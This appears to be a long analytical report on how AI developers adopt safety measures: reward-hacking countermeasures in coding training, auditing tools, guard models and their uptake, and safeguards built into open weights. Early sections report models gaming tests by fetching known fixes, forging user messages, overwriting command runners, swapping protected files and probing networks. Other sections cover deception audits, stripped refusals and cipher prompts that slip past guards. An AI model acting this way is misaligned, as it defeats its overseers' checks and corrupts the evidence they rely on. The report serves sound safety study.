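Developers often make coding tasks for training by taking a GitHub project as it stood before someone fixed a bug and asking the model to fix that bug. Early versions of these tasks left the real fix in the project's history, where a single command could reveal it. The maintainers of SWE-bench, a standard coding test, published a correction. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) shows a Qwen model learning to look at the history in uncorrected tasks, and Xiaomi applied the public correction to its own training tasks. *SWE-Master* (2026), a report on another coding model, cites Xiaomi's finding and describes intercepting the same kind of command.

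According to Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), removing a project's links to GitHub and its later history wasn't enough to stop the model from cheating. As training went on, the model reconnected the project to GitHub or downloaded a fresh copy. Honest work also requires downloads, so Alibaba couldn't just cut off the internet. Instead, it blocked any command that combined a project's address with a downloading tool, and told the model that the action was forbidden. Staff who read the model's attempts afterwards judged that the cheating had effectively stopped.

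DeepSeek has given the most detailed account of what such models try. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that runs DeepSeek's sandboxes, the sealed-off computers in which its models practise. Up to about 380,000 sandboxes run at once. Models forged messages that appeared to come from the user and searched system logs for leftover answers. Some tried to get around checks by overwriting the program that runs their commands. After DeepSeek restricted access to the files, one model tried to read a protected file by swapping its contents with those of another file. The attempt corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down. Other models scanned the network for copies of the code they were supposed to write. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered DeepSeek's account in its brief of 15 October 2026.

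DeepSeek now limits which files and internal channels a model can access, even when the model has administrator rights inside its sandbox. It also gives each task its own list of permitted network addresses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these controls solve only part of the problem, and their evaluation doesn't measure how much cheating they prevent.

Other developers use a judge model to detect cheating. Z.ai found that GLM-5.2 tried to cheat more often than its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. Z.ai added a filter that flags suspicious actions and a language model that examines them. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 already included a check for answers that falsely claimed to have followed instructions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes giving zero reward to solutions that a judge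 model identifies as successful hacks, and *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes removing confirmed hacks from training. It is unclear whether MiniMax, Mistral, Meta and xAI use similar checks.

#### Whether the fixes work

The best measurements come from Alibaba's Qwen team. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a monitor the team built that logs a model's commands, network use and file changes, and lowers the reward when they match a known form of cheating. Because the monitor works from actions, it avoids the problem OpenAI found with penalising reasoning. An automated reviewer regularly searches for new forms of cheating and adds them to the monitor's list.

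Across three coding benchmarks, the share of tasks the model passed by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it passed honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%, a large gain in real ability. But the total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a lab that reported only the total would seem to have made its model worse. The commercial case for the fix therefore depends partly on whether benchmarks themselves block cheating, as the corrected SWE-bench tries to do. The same monitor was used to train the model and to count the cheating, so any trick it failed to recognise was counted as honest work.

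A developer can also fail to carry a fix over to its next release. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, state that two-thirds of the training environments Xiaomi released with MiMo v2.6 leaked information through their project history, the flaw Xiaomi had described fixing in January. Based on conversations with lab employees, they also report that Chinese labs put too few people on the problem because project leads want senior researchers on capabilities. The two want to sell labs their own auditing service, so they have reason to stress the shortage.

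The leading labs had no complete solution to share either. Rogero cites a June 2026 audit by the coding company Cursor, which judged that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved a known answer in 63% of its successful solutions on one benchmark. In July, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on a test. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported in December that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Other developers can copy that improvement only if the labs explain how they achieved it.

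### Auditing a finished model

Anthropic released Petri, a free auditing tool, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation to investigate, for example a company assistant that discovers its employer is hiding a safety fault. An "auditor" model then plays the user and invents the emails and tools the situation needs. It can rewind a conversation and try another approach. A judge model scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception or flattery, and the researcher reads the worst ones. Petri runs on Inspect, free testing software from AISI.

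Anthropic's first trial of Petri covered 14 models and found that two of them, Grok 4 and Kimi K2, deceived users at concerning rates. This doesn't mean xAI or Moonshot has adopted Petri, since anyone who can send a model messages can audit it. It is unclear whether either company, or any other follower, runs the tool on its own models before release.

Chinese researchers test for deception. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, covers strategic deception and reward hacking. It found that safety reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection when agents' behaviour drifted over time. The laboratory is a research institute, and commercial labs have been slower to set up teams for this work. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, created an Alignment & Preparedness team in its Seed research unit in October 2026 and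 set out to hire ten researchers, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) relays a report that no other frontier lab in China had such a department. CMLKevin and Sun estimate that the main Chinese developers each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction.

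### Do useful methods travel faster?

By September 2026 Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Xiaomi had all described measures against reward hacking. They give mostly commercial reasons, saying that cheating spoils training data and makes test results meaningless. There is no comparable public record of deception audits. Concordia AI found in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

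Part of this contrast may come from what companies choose to publish. Engineers describe reward-hacking fixes in technical reports because the fixes are part of how they trained the model. A lab could audit its models for deception and publish nothing, particularly if the results were bad.

Anthropic's three remedies allow a fairer comparison because one paper published them all on the same day. Preventing cheating makes a model better at programming, and it is the remedy in wide use. More varied safety training doesn't improve programming. Inoculation prompting removes the side effects of cheating but not the cheating itself, so a lab that wants working code has no reason to use it. It is hard to tell whether any follower uses it, since it may be only one sentence in a training prompt. This fits the idea that labs adopt techniques that improve their products.

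This evidence doesn't show that publication caused the uptake. Moonshot was checking for false claims of success four months before Anthropic's paper came out, and DeepSeek's controls were a response to attacks on its own machines. The Qwen team cites OpenAI's work on monitoring, but it could hardly have trained a useful coding model without addressing the problem. The fixes also spread from SWE-bench's maintainers to Xiaomi, and from Xiaomi to SWE-Master, without involving a leading lab.

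## Guard models and whether deployers use them

Anyone who runs a model can add a guard model to screen its prompts and answers, whereas only those who train models can use preference training or the newer alignment methods. Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba, OpenAI and Mistral all offer free guard models. It is harder to find out how many deployers use one.

### How a guard model works

Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard model that the company released on 4 August 2026. Each request to Shieldstral contains an instruction, a yes-or-no question and the content to be checked. The instruction sets how strict to be and may define what counts as unsafe. The question might be whether the content promotes physical violence. The content can be a prompt, an answer, both together or an image. The model assigns one value to "yes" and another to "no", and the Bradley-Terry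 formula turns the difference into a score between 0 and 1. If the value for "yes" is 2 higher, the score is 0.88.

The deployer then chooses a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the service would act on content that scored 0.88, but at 0.9 it would let that content through. A lower threshold catches more harmful content but also flags more harmless requests. The deployer also decides whether the service refuses, replaces the answer, asks a person to look, or just keeps a record when content scores above the threshold.

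A guard can check the prompt, the answer or both. Checking the prompt avoids generating an answer that would be blocked, but an innocent-looking prompt can still lead to a harmful answer. Checking the answer catches that, but most guards need the complete text, and chatbots usually show their answers as they write them. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version that checks each new piece of text as it appears, so a service can stop an answer halfway.

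Some guards give the deployer less to adjust. Meta's Llama Guard labels content "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories the content violates. According to Mozilla's documentation, Mozilla's software returns no score for Llama Guard, so the deployer has no threshold to adjust. Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", which a deployer can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Alibaba created this label by training two versions of the guard on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples and applying it to the cases on which they disagreed.

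### Fixed categories and supplied policies

Most guards check for a fixed list of harms. Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* page lists 13 categories for Meta's smallest guard, which follow a scheme from the industry group MLCommons. Qwen3Guard has nine, including violence, self-harm, copyright violation and politically sensitive topics. The maker labels many examples according to its own rules and trains the guard to imitate the labels, without giving it the rules themselves. A deployer with different rules has to collect new examples and train the guard again.

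OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) presents two guards that work from a written policy. The deployer supplies the policy along with the content, and the guard reasons about how the policy applies to the content before giving a verdict. A gaming forum could write a rule against discussing cheats and change it the next day without retraining the guard. OpenAI had built the approach for its own services, and it trained the guard by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts.

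gpt-oss-safeguard is flexible, but OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better on complicated risks. OpenAI also found that reasoning makes gpt-oss-safeguard slow and expensive to run on everything, and that its accuracy drops when several policies apply at once. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the larger guard judged content correctly under every supplied policy 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. That standard is demanding, because if each item came with five policies and the errors were independent, a guard that got each policy right about 86% of the time would score only 46%.

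Small deployers may also lack the staff to write a good policy. In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made policies on protecting teenagers, described in its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). Shieldstral requires less, since a policy can be a single question and the model's 3 billion parameters fit on one ordinary graphics card. Mistral says in its announcement that the model matches guards up to seven times its size, but The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reports a lower figure from the accompanying paper, three times its size on standard text tests.

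### The free guards and how they compare

Some of the companies that release free guards have poor safety records. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave both Meta and Alibaba grades in the D range in its December 2025 AI Safety Index. Yet Meta did more than anyone to establish free guards, and Alibaba's are among the most accurate. A guard is a separate product, so a company can make a good one without changing how it tests or releases its main models. Alibaba also has a domestic reason to build one because, according to The Next Web, Chinese rules concentrate on political content and social stability.

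Building guard models has spread from company to company much as preference training did. NVIDIA, which calls its guards NemoGuard and Nemotron Safety Guard, built its August 2025 version on Meta's Llama 3.1, according to NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025). It had earlier made two guards by fine-tuning Llama Guard.

*TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guards on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts and on 5,000 answers to them. The table gives its results for the free guards from large companies. F1 combines the share of harmful items a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are right. A perfect guard would score 100.

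| Guard tested | Maker | Parameters | Judges by | F1 on prompts | F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | 8 billion | Fixed list | 73.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion | Fixed list | 66.5 | 62.9 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 9 billion | Fixed list | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | NVIDIA | 8 billion | Fixed list | 86.0 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 8 billion | Fixed list | 88.4 | 83.6 |
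| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6 billion | Fixed list | 85.5 | 81.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 21 billion | Supplied policy | 87.0 | 81.4 |

The smallest guard performs nearly as well as the largest, which helps anyone with little computing power. The ranking warrants some caution, because three Chinese language models, one of them a Qwen model, voted on which test items were harmful. Alibaba had also used Qwen models to label Qwen3Guard's training data, so Qwen3Guard may agree with the test partly because similar models labeled both.

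The guards also make different kinds of errors. In *TRACE*, ShieldGemma blocked a lot of safe content, while Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard mostly erred by letting harmful content through. But a guard that over-blocks on one test may not on another. When *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guards on harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, ShieldGemma raised no false alarms. IBM's Granite Guardian, which *TRACE* leaves out, wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three.

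Published scores can also overstate how well a guard performs, because makers and testers disagree about what is harmful. Alibaba reports an average F1 of 90.0 for its largest Qwen3Guard on seven English prompt tests, against 87.0 for the best rival, an academic guard called PolyGuard. Alibaba got that average by using whichever mode, strict or loose, scored higher on each test. Loose mode scored 82.8 and strict mode 68.9 on one test of chatbot conversations, but loose mode scored 76.0 and strict mode 91.4 on another. A deployer has to stick with one mode, and each averages about 86 over the seven tests, slightly below PolyGuard.

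All of these guard models perform poorly when text is disguised. When *TRACE* used prompts encoded with simple ciphers, the F1 score of YuFeng-XGuard, the best guard for checking answers, fell from 86 to 35.

### Why a good guard still blocks the wrong people

Because harmful prompts are rare, most prompts blocked by even an accurate guard are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, and its guard blocks 90% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the rest. It then blocks 900 harmful prompts and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 8% of the prompts it blocks are harmful.

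The share of a guard's blocks that are correct depends heavily on how common harmful prompts are. The same guard would be right in 48% of its blocks if one prompt in 100 were harmful, and in 91% if one in ten were. In *TRACE*, 57% of the prompts are harmful, so a guard with these error rates would be right in more than 99% of its blocks. Benchmarks therefore make guards look far more precise than they would be on ordinary traffic.

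Real guards also make more mistakes than the one in the example. PolyGuard's larger version had the most balanced errors on prompts in *TRACE*, missing 9.58% of harmful ones and flagging 9.11% of safe ones. At those rates, it would block about 91,000 harmless requests and 904 harmful ones in the million prompts above. Everyday prompts are probably easier to judge than the safe prompts in a safety benchmark, so it would block fewer harmless requests in practice, but that number would have to be roughly 100 times lower for half the blocks to be right.

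A small test in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a comparison of free guards, shows how much a few errors can change the share of alarms that are correct. Of the 945 answers tested, 6.5% were harmful. Running the same guard a different way produced 15 more false alarms and missed one more harmful answer, which lowered the share of correct alarms from 68.9% to 56.8%.

These numbers give deployers a reason to hesitate. At a 1% error rate, someone who sends 20 prompts a day would be wrongly blocked about every five days and might switch to a competitor. The people protected by the 900 correct blocks are mostly not customers, so the deployer gets little credit for them. Human review is also hard to scale, since checking 10,890 flagged prompts at 30 seconds each would take about 91 hours. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) compared commercial filters from Microsoft,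 Amazon, OpenAI and others, and concluded that stronger protection often makes a service less usable. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells a competing filter, but the calculations here support their conclusion.

OpenAI addresses this with two layers. In areas such as biology, small, fast classifiers flag anything that might be relevant, and a slower reasoning model examines only what they flag. In the example, the second layer would read about 1% of the traffic. If it cleared 95% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, it would stop 855 harmful prompts and about 500 harmless ones, so 63% of blocks would be correct. This takes a lot of computing when a service has to monitor many risky areas. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning, which a company that competes on price would find hard to match.

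A single simple guard is much cheaper. Cloudflare charges $0.484 per million input tokens (pieces of text) for *llama-guard-3-8b*, and DeepInfra charges $0.18 for *Llama-Guard-4-12B*. Screening a million prompts of 500 tokens each would cost about $242 or $90, plus the cost of the guard's own instructions, which are added to every request. That is little for a company with paying users, but it is a larger share of the bill for someone running a small model, because a guard with 8 billion parameters takes about as much computing to read a prompt as a chat model of the same size.

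Deployers face practical obstacles too. *AprielGuard* (2025) cites restrictive licences and the need for separate models to detect harmful content and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take over a model. At a November 2024 meeting in San Francisco organised by Mozilla and Columbia University, more than 45 experts discussed why developers leave out safety tools. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that many tools duplicate each other or don't work together, which makes them slow and costly to install. These obstacles mainly affect people who build on open-weight models, because most closed models are served with filters already in place.

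### Evidence of actual use

Alibaba's report describes guard models as "widely adopted", but it cites the papers that introduced them, which can't show how many services run one. François and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the investment firm a16z in which 46% of leaders at Fortune 500 companies strongly preferred open-source models. Those companies would have to arrange their own filtering, but their preference for open models doesn't show whether they have.

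#### Downloads

Hugging Face displays how many times a model was downloaded in the previous month. The page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* showed 59,013 downloads, and the page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b*, the chat model it came from, showed 7,394,917. That is about one download of the guard for every 125 of the chat model, although the two counts may come from different months. The gap is wider for the larger models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page showed 5,595 downloads, while *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports more than 3 million a month for gpt-oss-120b. LM Studio, an app for running models on one's own computer, also shows far fewer downloads for the guard, with 8,200 on its *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page and about 2 million on its *gpt-oss-20b* page.

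These ratios suggest that few people who download gpt-oss also download its companion guard. They don't show that the rest run it without protection. Someone could pair gpt-oss with Llama Guard, or call a guard on Cloudflare's servers without downloading anything. Download counts also don't measure how heavily each copy is used.

Alibaba's smallest guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, is a strong counterexample. Its Hugging Face page showed 1,334,225 downloads in a month, over 20 times the figure for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Its small size probably explains much of the difference. It has 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 21 billion for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, so it can run beside a chat model on modest hardware.

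Even so, some of those downloads are for purposes other than protecting users. Researchers often use guards to grade other models. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), for instance, uses WildGuard, a free guard from the Allen Institute for AI, to count how often models refuse. Alibaba shows that its Qwen3Guard can supply the reward when a developer trains a model to be safer. That training may do some good, but it would not put a guard in the finished service.

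#### Hosting platforms

Cloudflare and DeepInfra both sell Llama Guard as a separate model with its own price. A customer who rents a chat model from either host can add the guard by also sending each prompt to Llama Guard and paying for it, so using it takes a deliberate choice. The listings don't show how many customers do this, or whether either host also screens traffic with its own system.

The known users of guard models tend to be organisations that already had staff for this kind of work. Discord, the chat platform, helped test gpt-oss-safeguard before its release. IBM used its own filtering system on InstructLab, a project that lets the public contribute training data for language models. *OneShield* (2025) describes a bot that checked each contribution for harassment, sexual content and other violations, and held anything suspicious until a person had looked at it. Human review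 works there because there are far fewer contributions than chatbot prompts.

#### Scans of public servers

Ollama is free software for running open-weight models on a user's own machine. By default, only that machine can reach the model, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, and the scanning firm Censys searched for exposed machines over 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 of them in 130 countries (covered by The Hacker News in January 2026). About 23,000 machines that stayed online longer accounted for most of the activity. Nearly half of all the exposed machines offered tool use, which lets a model run code or contact other systems.

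At least 201 machines, about 0.1% of the total, ran standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. There may be more, because the researchers could see only the instructions that a machine revealed. The scan found that these machines operate outside the filters and monitoring that large platforms provide by default. It couldn't count how many had a guard installed, because it sorted models by family, with Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 the most common, and guards belong to the same families as ordinary models. Llama Guard is a Llama model, for example, and ShieldGemma is a Gemma 2 model. The scan would also miss companies that run a model behind their own website with a guard in between.

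Estimates of the number of exposed machines also depend on how researchers count them. In a separate search, Censys' *Ollama Drama* found about 10,600 exposed machines, of which some 1,500 answered a test question. The larger total includes many machines that appeared only briefly, and 36% of them were seen only once.

### Who controls the guard

A developer that releases a model's weights can release a guard with them, and a company that hosts the model can put the guard between the model and the public. Users cannot switch the guard off, though they can try to disguise their requests.

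Someone who runs an open-weight model for their own use is both the user and the operator. The guard is a separate program, and the chat model works just as well without it, so the operator can leave it out without any skill. *Open Technical Problems* calls such filters trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) makes the same point about all input and output controls on open-weight models. Only safeguards built into the weights could stay with the model wherever it is run.

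A guard works when the person seeking the harmful answer doesn't control the machine. For example, a hospital that runs an open-weight chatbot on its own servers can use a guard to protect patients, who can't turn it off. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* concludes that add-on filters still help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and that they give companies building on a model a ready-made safeguard. Guards could also make it harder for criminals to use exposed Ollama machines for spam or phishing at the owner's expense, but owners who left their machines open by mistake are unlikely to have installed one.

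When only some hosts add a guard model, those hosts protect their own ordinary customers but do little to stop a determined criminal, who can look for a host without a guard or download the weights.

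## Safeguards built into open weights

A safeguard built into a model's weights is included in every copy, unlike a separate guard model. The most common one is refusal training, but it doesn't remove dangerous knowledge from the weights. Researchers have therefore tried to keep that knowledge out of a model from the start, to remove it afterwards, and to make a model hard to retrain. Keeping the knowledge out has worked best so far, but a developer has to decide to do this before pretraining starts.

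### How often people remove safeguards

The fullest count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. 10a Labs found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. Other people made 8,164 compressed copies of such models, which run more easily on ordinary computers.

About 89 new originals appeared each month for most of the period. In November 2025, free software that automated the work became available, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. At these rates, roughly 44% of all originals date from the last four and a half months. The number of accounts publishing them grew from about 640 to more than 1,055.

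The share of new modified versions built on Chinese developers' weights rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and has stayed near half since. Four-fifths of the Chinese-derived versions are based on Alibaba's Qwen. 10a Labs attributes Qwen's share to its popularity, so the figures aren't evidence that Qwen's safeguards are weaker than other developers'.

Deleting a modified model from one site achieves little. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. One account's models have since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies remain under other accounts and on other services. On GitHub, where programmers share code, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used or recommended modified models. It classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious, for purposes such as fraud or malware, and the rest as ambiguous.

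These are counts of repositories that a language model sorted, so they show how easy modified models are to find, not how much harm they do. The harm is clearer for images. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

### Keeping hazardous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to produce a model that knows biology but not the parts most relevant to biological weapons. They work mainly at AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The team filtered the training data in two stages. First, a simple program searched each document for words on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these words, about 92% of the total,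 stayed in. A small classifier then checked the rest, separating worrying documents from ordinary science.

Because the classifier reads so few documents, it used only 0.83% as much computing as training the model did. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics chips.

The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered data and some without. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the blocklist flagged, more than 8% of the total. The filtered models scored at chance on one kind of sensitive-biology test, in which they could not compare the answer options. Their scores in other subjects did not measurably fall.

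Next the team attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text it had filtered out. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, but after 10,000 steps the filtered models still had far less of the dangerous knowledge than the unfiltered one. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it did undo circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous text. A safeguard that fails under harmless fine-tuning would also fail for honest companies that adapt a model to their own work.

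O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 steps is a lot in absolute terms, because each attack took about 17 hours on two chips and anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They expect the shortage of good hazardous text to be the larger obstacle for attackers.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Other teams had tried filtering out toxic text, which didn't reliably make models better behaved. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise facts because those come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to comply, almost anywhere.

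#### Finer filters and harder tests

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, because a harmless article may contain one hazardous paragraph. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters and were too small to learn anything dangerous, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

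The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction. Both methods had larger effects on larger models, and performance in biology fell slightly. The token-filtered model could still be trained to refuse medical questions, and it refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model. This eases the worry that a model must know a subject to decline questions about it. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

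*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), however, used the same medical stand-in and found that filtering out documents gave little protection. A filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, about 0.0005% of its pretraining text, to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. The paper's own method keeps the filter and adds one step after every 50 training steps to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. This raised the requirement about 20-fold to 2.09 million tokens, which is still only 0.01% of the pretraining text.

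O'Brien's models withstood 300 million tokens, and much of the difference probably comes from how each team defined recovery. Predicting the next word of a medical paper depends partly on style, which a model can learn quickly, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested particular facts. Medicine is also a broad subject, so a good deal of it survives in text that no filter would flag. Both studies used small models and a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so neither figure shows how long a filter would last in a model capable enough to be dangerous.

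### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it by fine-tuning it for harm. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that testing only the released version is a mistake because determined attackers will change it. They imagined an attacker who had expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

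They trained one version to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without much loss of ability. They trained others to be as capable as possible at hacking, or at biology with the help of a web browser.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. On OpenAI's four tests, it beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one test and trailed it on the other three. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, it scored about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

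Training on 264 practice hacking challenges made little difference. Without hints, none of the models, including o3, completed a simulated network attack. Later tests of GLM-5.3 have made that result out of date for open-weight models.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability. In biology, "High" means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI also argued that the release would add little risk because another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests.

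Under this argument, less careful developers set the standard. Each capable model they release makes the next one look like a smaller addition, even when the next one comes from a careful lab. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could reach dangerous levels without any single release looking decisive. They fine-tuned only their own model, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from rival models.

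#### Why filtering seemed to do little

OpenAI had filtered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data, reusing a filter it had built for GPT-4o, and had cut several biology datasets by about half. To measure the effect of the cut, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model without the same cut, after training both to stop refusing. The two models did equally well on general tests and on biology, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that the cut had no substantial effect.

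The simplest explanation is that a model can still learn a lot of biology from half of a biology dataset. O'Brien and colleagues removed every document their blocklist flagged during pretraining. Rathi and Radford's document filter set their model back about 30-fold on medicine, whereas halving a dataset only halves a model's exposure to it. The tests also differed. OpenAI mostly asked models to troubleshoot experiments and plan, which draws on general biology and reasoning that a hazard filter leaves in place, while O'Brien and colleagues asked about the specific knowledge they had tried to remove. And gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models, so other differences in training could have hidden a small effect of the cut.

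*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests from the conflicting results that filtering depends heavily on the details. It reports that removing a whole field of science works better than removing a niche topic. Model cards often omit how much data a developer removed, so a lab could truthfully say that it filters hazardous data and still release a model with most of the hazardous knowledge.

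### Unlearning what a model already knows

Unlearning appeals to developers that have already finished pretraining, because it works on the finished model. The best-known early work is *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced both a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing it. The first version of the test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity, and later versions have 3,668. Experts wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000.

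The questions cover knowledge close to dangerous knowledge, such as a precursor or a component of it, so that publishing them wouldn't help an attacker. Random guessing gives a score of 25%. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score doesn't prove that it could help, since using facts takes more than recalling them.

Their removal method is now usually called RMU, for representation misdirection for unlearning. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations, that later layers build on. RMU trains the model so that hazardous text produces meaningless activations, while ordinary text produces the same ones as before. It does this by making the following number small:

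loss = ‖h(hazardous) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(ordinary) − h₀(ordinary)‖²

Here h is the activations at a chosen layer of the model being trained, and h₀ is those of the original model. The direction u is random and fixed, c sets how far to push the activations along it, and α sets the weight on preserving ordinary abilities. The second term starts at zero because the two models are initially identical, and it grows whenever training damages the model's processing of ordinary text.

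Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for closed models, whose developers could apply it before offering the model to the public. Other researchers soon tested it against attackers who have the weights, and it performed badly. The model's later layers still contain much of what these attackers need, and brief fine-tuning can reconnect those layers. In Rathi and Radford's tests, a model unlearned with RMU, Li and colleagues' method, needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to recover its medical ability as a model trained with token removal.

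### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training starts from the fact that fine-tuning undoes unlearning, and it rehearses the attack. The main example, TAR (tampering attack resistance), also dates from 2024. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first scrambled a model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. They then repeated a cycle 750 times:

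1. Copy the model and attack the copy with 64 steps of fine-tuning.
2. Measure how confidently the attacked copy predicts hazardous text.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would leave its copy less certain.
4. In the same adjustment, penalise any loss of ordinary ability.

In symbols, with θ for the model's weights, TAR looks for the θ that minimises

λ₁ × average over attacks of R( attack(θ) ) + λ₂ × K(θ)

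where R is small when the attacked copy is uncertain about hazardous text, K is small when the model still handles ordinary text well, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. Calculating exactly how each weight affects the result of a whole attack would be too expensive. TAR instead works out which change would improve the attacked copy and applies that change to the original, which is only an approximation.

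Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the resulting model in up to 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning, and did the same to a model treated with RMU. The table shows the percentage of WMDP questions that Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly, with the scores after tampering averaged over the attacks.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU | RMU, after tampering | TAR | TAR, after tampering |
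|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

Tampering restored most of the knowledge that RMU had removed, but little of what TAR had removed. However, TAR lowered the model's accuracy in unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at keeping knowledge removed. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training.

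#### What the re-tests found

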